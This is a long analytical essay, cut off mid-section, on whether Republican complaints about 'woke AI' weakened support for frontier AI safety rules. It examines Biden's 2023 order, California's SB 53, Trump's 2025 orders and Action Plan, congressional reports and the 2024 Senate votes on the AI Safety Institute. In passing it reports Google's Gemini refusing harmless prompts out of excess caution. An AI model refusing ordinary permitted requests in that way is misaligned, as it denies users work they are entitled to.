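# Did complaints about "woke AI" weaken Republican support for frontier AI safety rules?

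## What the claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Since about 2023, many American conservatives have charged that AI models, or the rules governments put on them, suppress conservative speech or impose left-wing views. "Woke AI" is the popular name for what they object to, and *censorship complaint* is a plainer name for the charge itself. In the same years, state and federal lawmakers began writing safety laws for the most capable AI models, and Republicans split over them. One explanation for the resistance is that the complaint led Republicans to see "AI safety" as a euphemism for censorship and so to oppose it. This is plausible, but people would repeat it whether or not it was true, because the complaints and much of the opposition came from the same party at the same time.

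### Where the complaint came from

Many Republicans already expected political bias from technology companies when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2018, 85% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents thought it at least somewhat likely that social media companies censored political views the companies disliked, and by 2020 the share was 90%, according to Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020). Pew Research Center, which ran those surveys, got 93% in February 2024. Conservatives tested ChatGPT on subjects such as drag queen story hours, as *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023) recounts, and a tweet with 29 million views showed it declining to write a poem about Donald Trump's good qualities and then writing one about Joe Biden's. Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump* identified two allegations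 in the complaints, that OpenAI's staff had deliberately installed refusals on sensitive subjects and that they had programmed the remaining answers to lean left. Semafor heard that OpenAI had never made a rule about Trump, and judged the bias unintentional. Researchers did find bias, though. A Brookings team reproduced the difference between the two poems in April 2023, although it had gone by early May, and pointed to a German preprint that found a "left-libertarian orientation" in ChatGPT's answers.

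Google supplied the most famous example a year later. In February 2024 its Gemini app produced pictures of the American Founding Fathers as a racially diverse group. Google stopped the app from generating images of people as critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong, and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused harmless prompts. His explanation describes a mistake, but it also supports part of the critics' case, since Google had adjusted its model with diversity in mind. Republicans then turned to methods they had used on social media companies.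 Roose, in *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*, lists congressional subpoenas, a state attorney general's investigation and, in July 2025, a presidential order against "woke AI".

### What a frontier safety rule asks for

Everything in that history concerns *content policy*, meaning decisions about what an AI system may say, including rules on bias, misinformation and offensive output. *Frontier safety rules* are legal duties on the developers of the most capable models to address catastrophic risks. They may require a developer to publish a safety plan, test its models, submit to audits or report incidents.

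California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is an example of a frontier AI safety law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law of its kind. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do if it could. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it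 carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or it escapes the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot's refusal to praise a politician falls well outside this definition. A company could comply fully whether its model leaned left or right.

### How the two became attached

President Biden put them in one document, the executive order on AI that he signed on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) runs to some 35 pages in the Federal Register, and two parts of it matter here.

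In one part, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for instance by helping amateurs make biological weapons or by evading human control through deception. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their *model weights* (the learned numbers that make a model work) and the results of *red-teaming* (testing by people who try to make a system misbehave). Until the department set its own threshold, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later used, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

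The other part dealt with equity and discrimination. Biden said AI policy must be consistent with "advancing equity and civil rights". He directed the Attorney General to coordinate federal action on algorithmic discrimination, the Labor Department to issue guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department to do the same for tenant screening. A health task force was to work on building "equity principles" into medical AI.

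These two parts of the order overlapped slightly, which made it harder for a critic to attack one and spare the other. The order's definition of red-teaming gives "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as its first example of the flaws that testers look for, so a duty to report red-team results could in principle extend to what a model says about race or sex. However, the order also listed the results that companies had to report until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had written testing guidance. The list covered biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, but not bias. The definition gives some support for reading content policy into the safety provisions, but the list is stronger evidence that the two were separate.

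Trump had linked the two subjects within weeks. Defense One (2024) reported that at a rally in late 2023 he promised to repeal the order and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans' speech. The Republican Party (2024) included the repeal in the platform its convention adopted in July 2024, saying the order "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology's development. In its place, the party promised AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

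Those lines do not prove that the complaint drove the repeal, though people often cite them as proof. The platform gives two grounds for repeal without ranking them, does not identify which provisions were the left-wing ones, and never mentions testing or reporting. The passage appears under the heading "Champion Innovation", between cryptocurrency and space, while the plank on dismantling censorship comes six chapters later and does not mention AI. This placement suggests an economic motive, but it is thin evidence. The drafters also did not speak for everyone at the convention. Delegates in Milwaukee told reporters that they wanted a Trump administration to take AI's dangers seriously, according to Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (2024).

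The same mixture appeared in the Senate that summer, when the Commerce Committee approved a bill to give permanent legal authority to the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), the federal body inside NIST that tests advanced models. According to MeriTalk, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, called the institute "radical" and criticised NIST for listing the amplification of "systemic biases" among AI's risks. Three other Republican senators sponsored the bill.

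Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. This ended both the reporting duties and the equity provisions, so the revocation alone cannot show which of them he objected to.

### Three claims and two readings

The complaint about "woke AI" can be read in two ways. On the *narrow reading*, it concerns only content policy, and a conservative can hold it while favouring strict tests for biological weapons risk. On the *wholesale reading*, it condemns AI safety institutions and rules as such. Some conservatives hold the wholesale view. *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, an essay in the newsletter The Dossier, claims that the people in that movement are "building the infrastructure for automated censorship". A philosopher hostile to the Trump administration attributes a similar view to it,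 arguing in the Miami Herald that it treats AI safety standards as ideological impositions. These two sources show that the wholesale reading exists, but not how many Republicans share it.

Three hypotheses then compete over what the complaint did.

The *push claim* is that complaints about "woke AI" turned Republicans against frontier safety rules they would otherwise have supported or had no opinion on. Conservative media are one possible channel. In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, Hansen (2026) studies how Fox News discusses AI risk and treats the network as central to forming approval of government AI policy.

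The *cover claim* is that Republicans opposed the rules for other reasons and used complaints about "woke AI" to justify their opposition. This best fits the *tech right*, the investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who favour light regulation. An investor may dislike reporting duties because they cost money, but find that voters respond better to complaints about "censorship".

The *reverse claim* is that the complaint strengthened Republican support for safety rules, because if the people running AI companies despise conservatives, the government should watch those companies. The people who reason this way are probably on the *populist right*, nationalist and religious conservatives who distrust large technology companies. People who believe a company censors them may or may not want it regulated. In the Pew Research Center's 2020 figures, 90% of Republicans believed that social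 media companies engaged in censorship, and 48% wanted more regulation of technology companies, compared with 46% of Democrats. By 2024, the share wanting more regulation had fallen to 45% among Republicans and risen to 60% among Democrats.

The claims lead to different expectations. The column for the cover claim shows what we would expect if that claim were the full explanation. The table uses AISI's original name, although the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

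| Evidence | Push claim | Cover claim | Reverse claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | More Republican opposition where the complaint has taken hold | Same opposition whether or not anyone raises the complaint | Those who press the complaint hardest vote for rules on AI companies |
| Stated reasons | Censorship comes early and attaches to specific provisions | Cost, innovation and China do the work; censorship is an extra | Company bias is a reason to regulate |
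| Treatment of AISI | Officials cut testing because they take it for censorship | Officials keep what industry and security agencies find useful, perhaps under a new label | Officials keep or strengthen it as a check on companies |
| Opinion over time | Support for rules falls as the complaint spreads, most among those who believe it | Little change that traces to the complaint | Support rises, most among those who think AI companies biased |

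The push and cover claims are the hardest to tell apart, because a senator who votes no and blames censorship fits both. A bill with no provisions on bias or speech would help test them. If the push claim is true and Republicans hold the complaint in its narrow form, they should oppose such a bill less. If the cover claim is true, they should keep opposing it but give another reason. If the push claim is true in its wholesale form, they should keep opposing it for the same reason. A vote against the bill therefore counts against the narrow version of the push claim but doesn't distinguish between the other two possibilities. That requires knowing what the opponents said, and whether they opposed such rules before they had heard of woke AI.

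Complaints about "woke AI" could have weakened some Republicans' support for frontier AI safety rules and strengthened others', while a third group used the complaints to justify positions they held for other reasons. An average effect near zero would therefore not rule out large effects in opposite directions.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The claim that complaints about "woke AI" weakened Republican support for frontier AI safety rules is true only if Republicans supported those rules less than they would have had the complaints never caught on, with everything else the same. We can observe only the support they actually gave. A Republican who denounces woke AI and votes against a safety bill might have voted against it anyway.

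The presidency also changed hands in January 2025, so federal AI policy passed from a Democratic president to a Republican one. Partisanship alone could explain some of the opposition to Biden's order, and so could the order's form. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the order for a reason unrelated to speech. R Street's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* quotes him blaming its "unilateral authority" for politicising the issue and derailing bipartisan work in Congress.

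Industry also pressed for less regulation. Fortune (2024) described JD Vance, then the vice-presidential candidate, as influenced by ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted less AI regulation. A political committee called Leading the Future, with $100 million, later made the sponsor of a New York safety bill its first target, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Rivalry with China was another argument against regulation. The Washington Examiner reported that critics warned Biden's order put American dominance at risk, and a Republican could believe that without caring what ChatGPT wrote about Trump.

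News coverage usually mentions these motives together. Fortune (2025) connected the language of the order Trump signed in January 2025 to replace Biden's policy to Musk's warnings about "woke AI", and quoted an advocacy group that saw out-innovating the rest of the world as Trump's top priority. After the 2024 election, the Associated Press expected Republican lawmakers to avoid anything that might suppress "innovation or free speech" (*The outlook is uncertain for AI regulations*, ABC News). The measures it was discussing mostly concerned election deepfakes and misinformation, which are matters of content policy, so the passage is better evidence for the narrow reading than for any effect on frontier rules.

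The reverse claim, that these complaints strengthened Republican support, has the same problem. Some Republicans became more supportive of AI safety in 2025 when Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, as Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* describes. But Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists copyright, child protection, unemployment and theology among the sources of conservative unease about AI. A Republican who starts to support regulation because a chatbot harmed a child was not persuaded by the complaint about censorship.

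Researchers can test the claim in several ways, but each has a weakness. They can compare Republican support before and after the complaint spread, but other changes came in the same years. They can compare Republicans who voice the complaint with those who do not, but the two groups probably already differed in ideology or donors. Comparing bills that touch on speech with bills that do not controls for more background differences, but legislators write bills with likely objections in mind. Of these methods, only an experiment can isolate the complaint's effect, by showing it to a random half of a sample and then asking everyone about safety rules. It will miss the effect of whatever respondents had already heard, and its sample will not include senators.

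## What Republican reports and orders say the complaint is about

Republicans in Congress and the White House have set out the censorship complaint in four main official documents. In December 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, on what they saw as federal attempts to control AI. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and released a broader policy plan, *America's AI Action Plan*. Later that year, staff working for Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, completed the committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*. Outside government, MRC Free Speech America, part of a conservative media-monitoring group called the Media Research Center, lists Biden's AI order among 57 "censorship initiatives".

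The table sorts the main passages by what they object to. "Content policy" covers what models may say, or rules about it. "Safety institutions" covers the bodies that test or study advanced models. The last column covers government rules on AI, whatever their subject.

| Text | Content policy | Safety institutions | AI regulation in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Judiciary staff report | Federal grants for tools that flag misinformation; federal pressure on AI companies over "misinformation" and "bias" | AISI's testing agreements with two companies, listed as a sign of pressure | Congress should avoid needless rules that give officials leverage over companies |
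| Senate Commerce Committee report | NIST guidance on hateful, biased, false and obscene output | AISI's testing, described as part of a censorship apparatus; a call for speech guardrails on CAISI | Guardrails should come before any new federal AI regulation |
| White House order | Two principles for the language models that agencies buy | None | Government should be "hesitant" to regulate private models |
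| White House plan | Removal of misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal risk guidance | None | Removal of "red tape"; less federal money for states with burdensome AI rules |
| MRC Free Speech America | Google's Gemini and its treatment of conservative views | AISI, described as a means of restricting information | Biden's whole order, classed as censorship |

Every text has an objection in the content column. In the safety column, congressional staff and the activists object to AISI, but the White House, which was running the renamed institute by July 2025, does not.

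### The House report

The House report came from the Judiciary Committee and its subcommittee on the "weaponization" of the federal government, which had already investigated officials' dealings with social media companies. Committee staff described two "AI censorship threats": federal funding for AI tools that censor other people's speech, and federal pressure on AI developers to build censorship into their own models.

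The first threat, federal funding for online censorship tools, has little to do with frontier AI. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a Republican member of the subcommittee, describes its February 2024 report that the National Science Foundation was giving universities and non-profits multi-million-dollar grants to develop tools for censoring online speech "at scale". Such a tool might scan posts and flag those it classes as misinformation. This account gives Republicans who accept it a reason to cut research grants, but not to oppose testing frontier AI for biological weapons risk.

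The second threat involves safety institutions because the speech at issue is the AI model's own output. The staff cited AISI's August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the institute access to major new models before their release, as one sign that the Biden administration was pressing companies. The worry, carried over from social media, is that a company that deals regularly with officials may treat their suggestions as orders. With early access, officials can also make those suggestions while the model is still easy to change.

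The agreements are weak evidence for this. They show that officials had the access they would need to press for changes to a model's political answers, but not that anyone did so. A request from AISI that a company alter a political answer would be better evidence, comparable to the emails about Twitter posts that Senate staff later published. The agreements are equally consistent with AISI using its early access to test whether models would help with weapons and cyberattacks.

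The staff also quoted Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. Lukianoff warned that a regulatory panic could let a few people decide which ideas and questions everyone else may explore, in the name of "safety" or "alignment" (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). This quotation is the closest the House report comes to the wholesale reading, since it presents the field's two central words as possible pretexts. But Lukianoff was describing how officials could abuse the words, and someone who shares his fear could still support a law that defines safety as narrowly as California's does. He also applied the warning to Republicans. When Trump set out principles for unbiased AI, Lukianoff objected that having the government decide what they mean in practice "is where things always get hairy", as R Street reported.

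Most of the report's recommendations to Congress concern content. The staff wanted federal agencies to stay out of companies' decisions about algorithms and training data where the aim is to reduce "misinformation" or "bias". They also wanted Congress to end funding for censorship research and collaboration with foreign bodies on AI regulation that leads to censorship. The last recommendation is broader and opposes needless regulation that gives the government coercive leverage. If regulators can punish a company over how it tests its models for weapons risks, they can also hint that the punishment will be lighter if its chatbot gives answers they like. By this reasoning, someone who cares only about speech has a reason to oppose rules that have nothing to do with speech.

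The leverage argument is stronger against rules that give officials more discretion. An agency that could withhold a licence before each release would have a great deal of leverage over a company. A law like SB 53, which requires a company to publish a safety plan and follow it, gives officials much less, because the company writes the plan and the public can see whether officials are punishing it for something else. The word "needless" also allows for rules that Congress thinks necessary.

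The Judiciary staff did not speak for all House Republicans. The day before their report appeared, a bipartisan task force led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, released its own. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) describes the task force's report as 253 pages long, with 89 recommendations.

### Cruz's argument from CISA

Cruz's staff cited the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) as a precedent. Congress created CISA in 2018 to protect federal networks and critical infrastructure such as power grids. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously and Trump signed it. By the 2020 election, state and local election officials were also sending CISA social media posts they considered false, and CISA was forwarding them to the platforms, a practice it called "switchboarding". The Senate Commerce Committee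 reproduces emails in which a Maryland official reported tweets about mail-in ballots, CISA official Brian Scully passed them to Twitter, and Twitter confirmed that it had acted on them.

In January 2021 CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, turned its task force on foreign influence into a team that dealt with misinformation from any source, including Americans. Committee staff spent months asking the department which statute allowed this work, and its written answer cited none. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, had justified the work by saying that "the most critical infrastructure is our cognitive infrastructure", a category that no law mentions.

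The staff then argued that NIST and the National Science Foundation had begun to build a similar apparatus for AI models. They cited NIST's guidance on generative AI, a NIST testing programme called ARIA, and the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. They recommended that, before considering any new federal AI regulation, Congress enact guardrails to stop federal AI programmes, including CAISI, from curtailing speech in the name of preventing harm.

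The CISA history is fairly persuasive as an account of *mission creep*, the gradual spread of an agency's work beyond its purpose. The statute concerns information systems and physical infrastructure, and the officials who policed misinformation could not point to a clause that covered it. Scully also acknowledged in a deposition that the platforms would not have moderated the posts if nobody had flagged them. The companies' replies, printed at the end of the report, dispute part of the story. Meta said that its moderation decisions were its own, and Google said that officials in the meetings it attended generally did not raise individual pieces of content. Both companies had an interest in saying so. Their answers address whether CISA coerced anyone, but mostly do not dispute that it forwarded posts.

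The case against Biden is weaker. The report's subtitle blames his administration for turning CISA into the "Thought Police", but the main events began while Trump was president. The department set up the task force in March 2018, the switchboarding took place in 2020, and a Stanford partnership that flagged posts to the platforms began that same year. These dates do support the general argument, because they suggest that agencies drift from their missions under either party.

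The staff offer much less evidence for the step from CISA to AI. To show where the research resource was heading, they cite a Berkeley project on whether language models can measure such things as income inequality and the representation of race in stories. That project is social science and restricts nobody's speech. Under a heading about plans "to Censor AI", they discuss memos that set up a group of government lawyers. The passages they quote are about using AI responsibly and guarding against its misuse, and they fault the first memo for not mentioning the First Amendment. Elsewhere they speculate that it "may have been only a matter of time" before the administration imposed a censorship regime on AI.

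Cruz's report also quotes the NIST guidance selectively. It quotes four of the guidance's twelve categories of risk: violent or hateful content, harmful bias, threats to "information integrity", and obscene or abusive content. These four concern speech, and a conservative could reasonably object to a federal agency advising companies on some of them. But the first category NIST listed was help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the report does not mention that the guidance covers weapons.

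The precedent gives some reason to object to testing models for biological or cyber risks, because the boundary between security and speech is less clear for a chatbot than for a power grid. A language model causes harm largely through what it writes, so a tester who checks whether it will help with a pathogen is examining text, and the usual remedy is to make the model refuse. Officials who have asked for refusals about pathogens could later ask for refusals about "dangerous" opinions on vaccines. CISA's work drifted similarly, from protecting voting machines to protecting what people believed about voting.

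This is a reason to limit the tester's job. The law that governs CISA already has such a limit, because it defines a cybersecurity threat as an action "not protected by the First Amendment". CISA's history shows that a definition is not enough, so Congress would also need a way to see what officials ask of companies. The committee recommends this for federal communications that may affect speech. The report does not propose that CISA stop defending computer networks because some of its staff policed tweets. The same reasoning would let CAISI keep its weapons and cyber tests but forbid it to work on political speech.

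One footnote goes further than the recommendations, citing a frontier safety rule as evidence that the Biden administration was building a "censorship apparatus for AI". The Commerce Department proposed the rule in September 2024 to continue the reporting duties in Biden's order. The staff do not explain how it would censor anyone. The most likely link is the order's definition of red-teaming, which they quote because it mentions "discriminatory outputs". The same footnote cites the House report, so the two documents' findings are not independent.

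The committee wants speech guardrails in place before any new AI regulation, and this sequence may matter more than the footnote. Under that sequence, an objection to content policy would also hold up rules on biological weapons. A Republican who sincerely holds this position should drop the objection once Congress has adopted the guardrails, in the safety bill or separately.

### The "woke AI" order and the AI Action Plan

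Trump's order, which applies to federal purchasing, is the clearest example of the narrow reading. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accuracy and candour about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as the main problem. Its examples include the Founding Fathers episode and a chatbot that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people. The order has no provision on AISI, weapons, or tests for catastrophic risk.

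The enforcement measures are mild. The order told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as a model's *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions to it), specifications and evaluations, and to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. OMB issued the resulting memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, the memo makes vendors supply information about their products but does not bar agencies from buying any particular model. The policy is in force, and a letter from the Department of Energy (2026) tells its contracting staff that all new solicitations and orders for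 language models must include the two principles.

These duties resemble milder frontier safety rules, which also rely on disclosure. Since the administration wrote this memo, it probably did not find all such paperwork intolerable. But companies can avoid these duties by declining federal contracts, an option they would not have under a statute. Trump's drafters made the same distinction when they wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

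The order's critics think it does what it condemns. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) calls it "coerced ideological compliance" because companies must guess what officials will consider biased. Its example is Missouri's attorney general, who wrote to four technology companies after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Both sides of this dispute are arguing about content policy.

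The AI Action Plan covers far more than the order does, and its free-speech section is a small part of it. That section recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use to manage AI risks. R Street's analysts noticed that neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in the framework. The drafters were apparently objecting to the framework's reputation, or had confused it with the later guidance on generative AI, which does discuss misinformation. The deletions would not change any guidance on weapons or loss of control.

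Elsewhere the plan keeps a good deal of what AI safety researchers had asked for:

- **Evaluation.** LawAI, a research institute on AI law, welcomed the plan's attention to the risk that advanced models could help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and its reliance on CAISI to set standards. The Federation of American Scientists likewise noted the plan's proposal for an "AI evaluation ecosystem".
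- **Interpretability.** This is research into why a model produces the output it does. The plan's stated reason for funding it, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), is that developers often cannot explain a specific output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.
- **Control and robustness.** Control research looks for ways to keep a system within limits even if it misbehaves, and robustness research for ways to make it withstand attack. The plan assigns both, with interpretability, to a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to IAPS, a think tank on AI policy.

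The plan also has CAISI check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. So the White House did not regard federal testing of AI models as inherently censorship, and it was willing to have CAISI examine political speech in foreign models.

The plan changed the terminology of AI safety more than the work itself. It has sections on evaluation, control and interpretability. But the phrase "AI safety" does not appear in it, as the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out. Steptoe attributes the absence to the administration's dislike of the concept. The complaint about "woke AI" may have contributed to that dislike, but so may the administration's wish to sound optimistic about AI. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety.

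All of this is government research, standards and testing, and the plan creates no legal duties for frontier model developers. Its section on regulation is called "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", and it would have agencies limit funding for states whose AI rules might hinder the effectiveness of that money. The censorship complaint is in a separate section. The White House thus opposed new rules on AI companies, but in this document it justified that position by citing innovation and growth. That pattern counts against the wholesale version of the push claim, at least for the people who wrote the plan. It doesn't fit the cover claim especially well either, since drafters who wanted to use censorship as an excuse for opposing safety rules would have had an obvious place for it in the section on regulation.

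### How far the complaint reaches

The Media Research Center classes all of Biden's AI order as a censorship initiative, without separating the equity provisions from the reporting duties. It says AISI's purpose was to spread safety practices "for restricting the information AI algorithms provided", and that such a policy requires "subjective determinations on what speech to favor". It was therefore disappointed that the new administration kept the institute, and complained that officials had "simply rebranded it" instead of dismantling it. Someone who objected only to the institute's work on bias and misinformation would have had no reason to mind, provided that work stopped.

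The group's reasoning depends on treating every restriction on information as a choice between viewpoints. Deciding that a model should not explain how to make a pathogen more transmissible takes judgment, but it favours neither party's opinions. The group also gets important facts wrong. The order gave the Commerce Secretary 270 days to consult the public and report on models whose weights anyone can download, but the group claims that it caused a 270-day pause in research on whether AI should be open source, to Google's benefit. The group also calls OpenAI an open-source competitor of Google, although OpenAI's leading models at the time were closed.

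R Street gives the opposite answer. Its analysts also dislike "woke AI" but see the serious threat in state laws against algorithmic discrimination, such as the one Colorado adopted in May 2024, because these laws bind private companies. They point out that the order and the plan do not directly regulate how anyone builds a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants more regulation, reaches a similar view in *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*. It finds that many of the plan's provisions have bipartisan support, and names the requirement for "objective" models as one of the parts likely to divide the parties. If both groups are right, the dispute over "woke AI" and the work on catastrophic risk can proceed side by side, as they do in the plan.

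Two things weaken that separation. First, AI companies use the word "safety" for filters against slurs as well as for tests of weapons knowledge. Trump's supporters have complained that "safety guardrails" censor conservative views, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025), and someone who learned the word from that argument may assume an "AI safety bill" is about restricting speech. Second, a remedy for a narrow complaint can be broad enough to remove frontier safety rules too. To stop laws like Colorado's, R Street wants Congress to override state AI rules, and it cites as a model the proposed ten-year moratorium on nearly all state AI regulation. Trump pursued the same general aim in a December 2025 order against state AI laws.

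None of these texts can show that the complaint changed a Republican's mind. Cruz's attack on AISI and the party platform's promise to repeal Biden's order both date from the summer of 2024, months before the House report and more than a year before the Senate one, so the reports are better evidence of how Republicans argued for a position some of them already held. Staff also write such documents to make a case. They would choose much the same examples whether fear of censorship had shaped their view of safety rules or they had found that talk of censorship persuaded colleagues better than talk of compliance costs.

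## How the federal AI safety institute and a safety-minded company were treated

Closing an institute or banning a supplier may deprive the government of something it wants, while writing a hostile report carries little such risk. How Republicans voted on safety work and ran it is therefore better evidence of what they objected to than their reports are. In 2024 a Senate committee voted to make AISI permanent, and in 2025 the Trump administration took it over. In 2026 the administration blacklisted Anthropic, an AI company that built its reputation on safety, after the company refused to lift limits on how the military could use its models.

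### The Commerce Committee's votes of July 2024

AISI had grown out of Biden's executive order, so the next president could have ended it with a signature. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) was a bill to give it a basis in law. As introduced, the bill would have the institute help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems, and study subjects such as model safety, reliability, security, interpretability and privacy. That list of research subjects does not include fairness or bias. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill. By the end of 2024 it had four Republican sponsors: Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn, Roger Wicker and Mike Rounds.

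The Commerce Committee took it up on 31 July 2024, when Democrats held the majority. The table shows the main votes, drawn from Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*, Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) and the Senate Commerce Committee's official results (2024).

| Proposal | Effect | Result |
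|---|---|---|
| Cruz amendment on Biden's order | Repeal all of it, including reporting duties and equity provisions | Failed, 14 to 12, on party lines |
| Cruz amendment on equity | Forbid agencies to promote certain ideas about race, sex and bias in AI | Passed |
| Cruz amendment on outside staff | Certify and audit the work of fellows and contractors | Passed |
| Cruz amendment on foreign agreements | Require Congress to approve international AI agreements | Failed; Young was the only Republican against |
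| Cruz amendment on the environment | Remove environmental impact assessments | Failed |
| The bill as amended | Give AISI legal authority | Approved by voice vote |

Press accounts of the equity amendment differ enough to change its meaning. MeriTalk described a ban on guidance that one race or sex is superior to another, or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Such a ban sounds symbolic, since few AI guidelines contain such claims. Nextgov called it the "no woke AI" amendment and mentioned critical race theory, while Transformer quoted clauses about equitable design.

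The text that the committee sent to the full Senate in December 2024 contains both the symbolic part and a practical one. It would give the president seven days to forbid federal agencies to require, recommend, promote or encourage any of thirteen ideas. The first nine concern race and sex in general. The other four concern AI:

- that AI systems should be designed equitably, to prevent *disparate impacts* (results that fall more heavily on one group, whether or not anyone intended it);
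- that developers should modify their input data for the same purpose;
- that they should carry out equity assessments before releasing a system;
- that agencies should review developers' data to check that it fits the agency's view of bias or misinformation and contains nothing contrary to the government's position.

The last item is the most direct version of the censorship complaint, and the other three would have barred agencies from promoting much of what the equity half of Biden's order was meant to achieve. None of the thirteen concerns weapons, cyberattacks or tests for either. The amendment puts the narrow reading into statutory language, and the committee added it to a bill that would have made the safety institute permanent.

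According to Axios (2024), Cruz had also filed an amendment to replace the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations based on Biden's order, the Biden White House's "AI Bill of Rights" or similar documents. The amendment, which had no co-sponsors, also included the language about a racist or sexist United States.

The party-line vote on repeal may not show that Republicans opposed frontier safety rules. Repeal would have ended the duty to report red-team results, but Trump had promised it, the party had just put it in its platform, and the election was three months away. A Republican could evidently want to repeal Biden's order but keep its testing institute. Young, a lead sponsor of the bill to preserve AISI, voted with his party on repeal, although he was willing to break with it over foreign agreements.

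The voice vote is harder to interpret because nobody recorded who supported the bill. But members who wanted their opposition on the record could ask for a roll call. They did so the same day for the CREATE AI Act, a bill to give researchers access to computing power and data, which passed 19 to 7.

### What Cruz objected to

Cruz had two objections to the institute, and only one had much to do with speech. According to MeriTalk, he said that the bill would write into law a "radical AI Safety Institute" controlled by the White House's political staff and people from large technology companies. In that statement he called the institute radical because of who would run it, but he had also been complaining about NIST's attention to misinformation and bias, so censorship was part of his case.

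In his opening statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Sen. Cruz*, he also objected that existential dangers from AI were "all theoretical" and said that nobody had seen such damage. He argued that wealthy AI companies exaggerated the danger, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then welcomed a bureaucracy that would protect them from smaller competitors. He called this *regulatory capture*, in which an industry comes to control the body that oversees it.

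Cruz grouped extinction with bias when he mocked a bureaucracy that would stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change" and annihilating humanity. A listener who already disliked rules on bias could have concluded that extinction risk was the same kind of concern. But his argument about regulatory capture and his claim that the dangers are theoretical don't depend on any complaint about speech. He also accepted that some risks, such as cybersecurity, were real enough to guard against now.

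Cruz's stated reasons were similar on the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, the bill that came closest to a binding safety rule that day. It would have required companies that deploy "critical-impact" AI to carry out detailed risk assessments. Cruz tried to limit the bill to high-impact uses such as critical infrastructure and national security, citing cost and restrictions on innovation, according to Nextgov.

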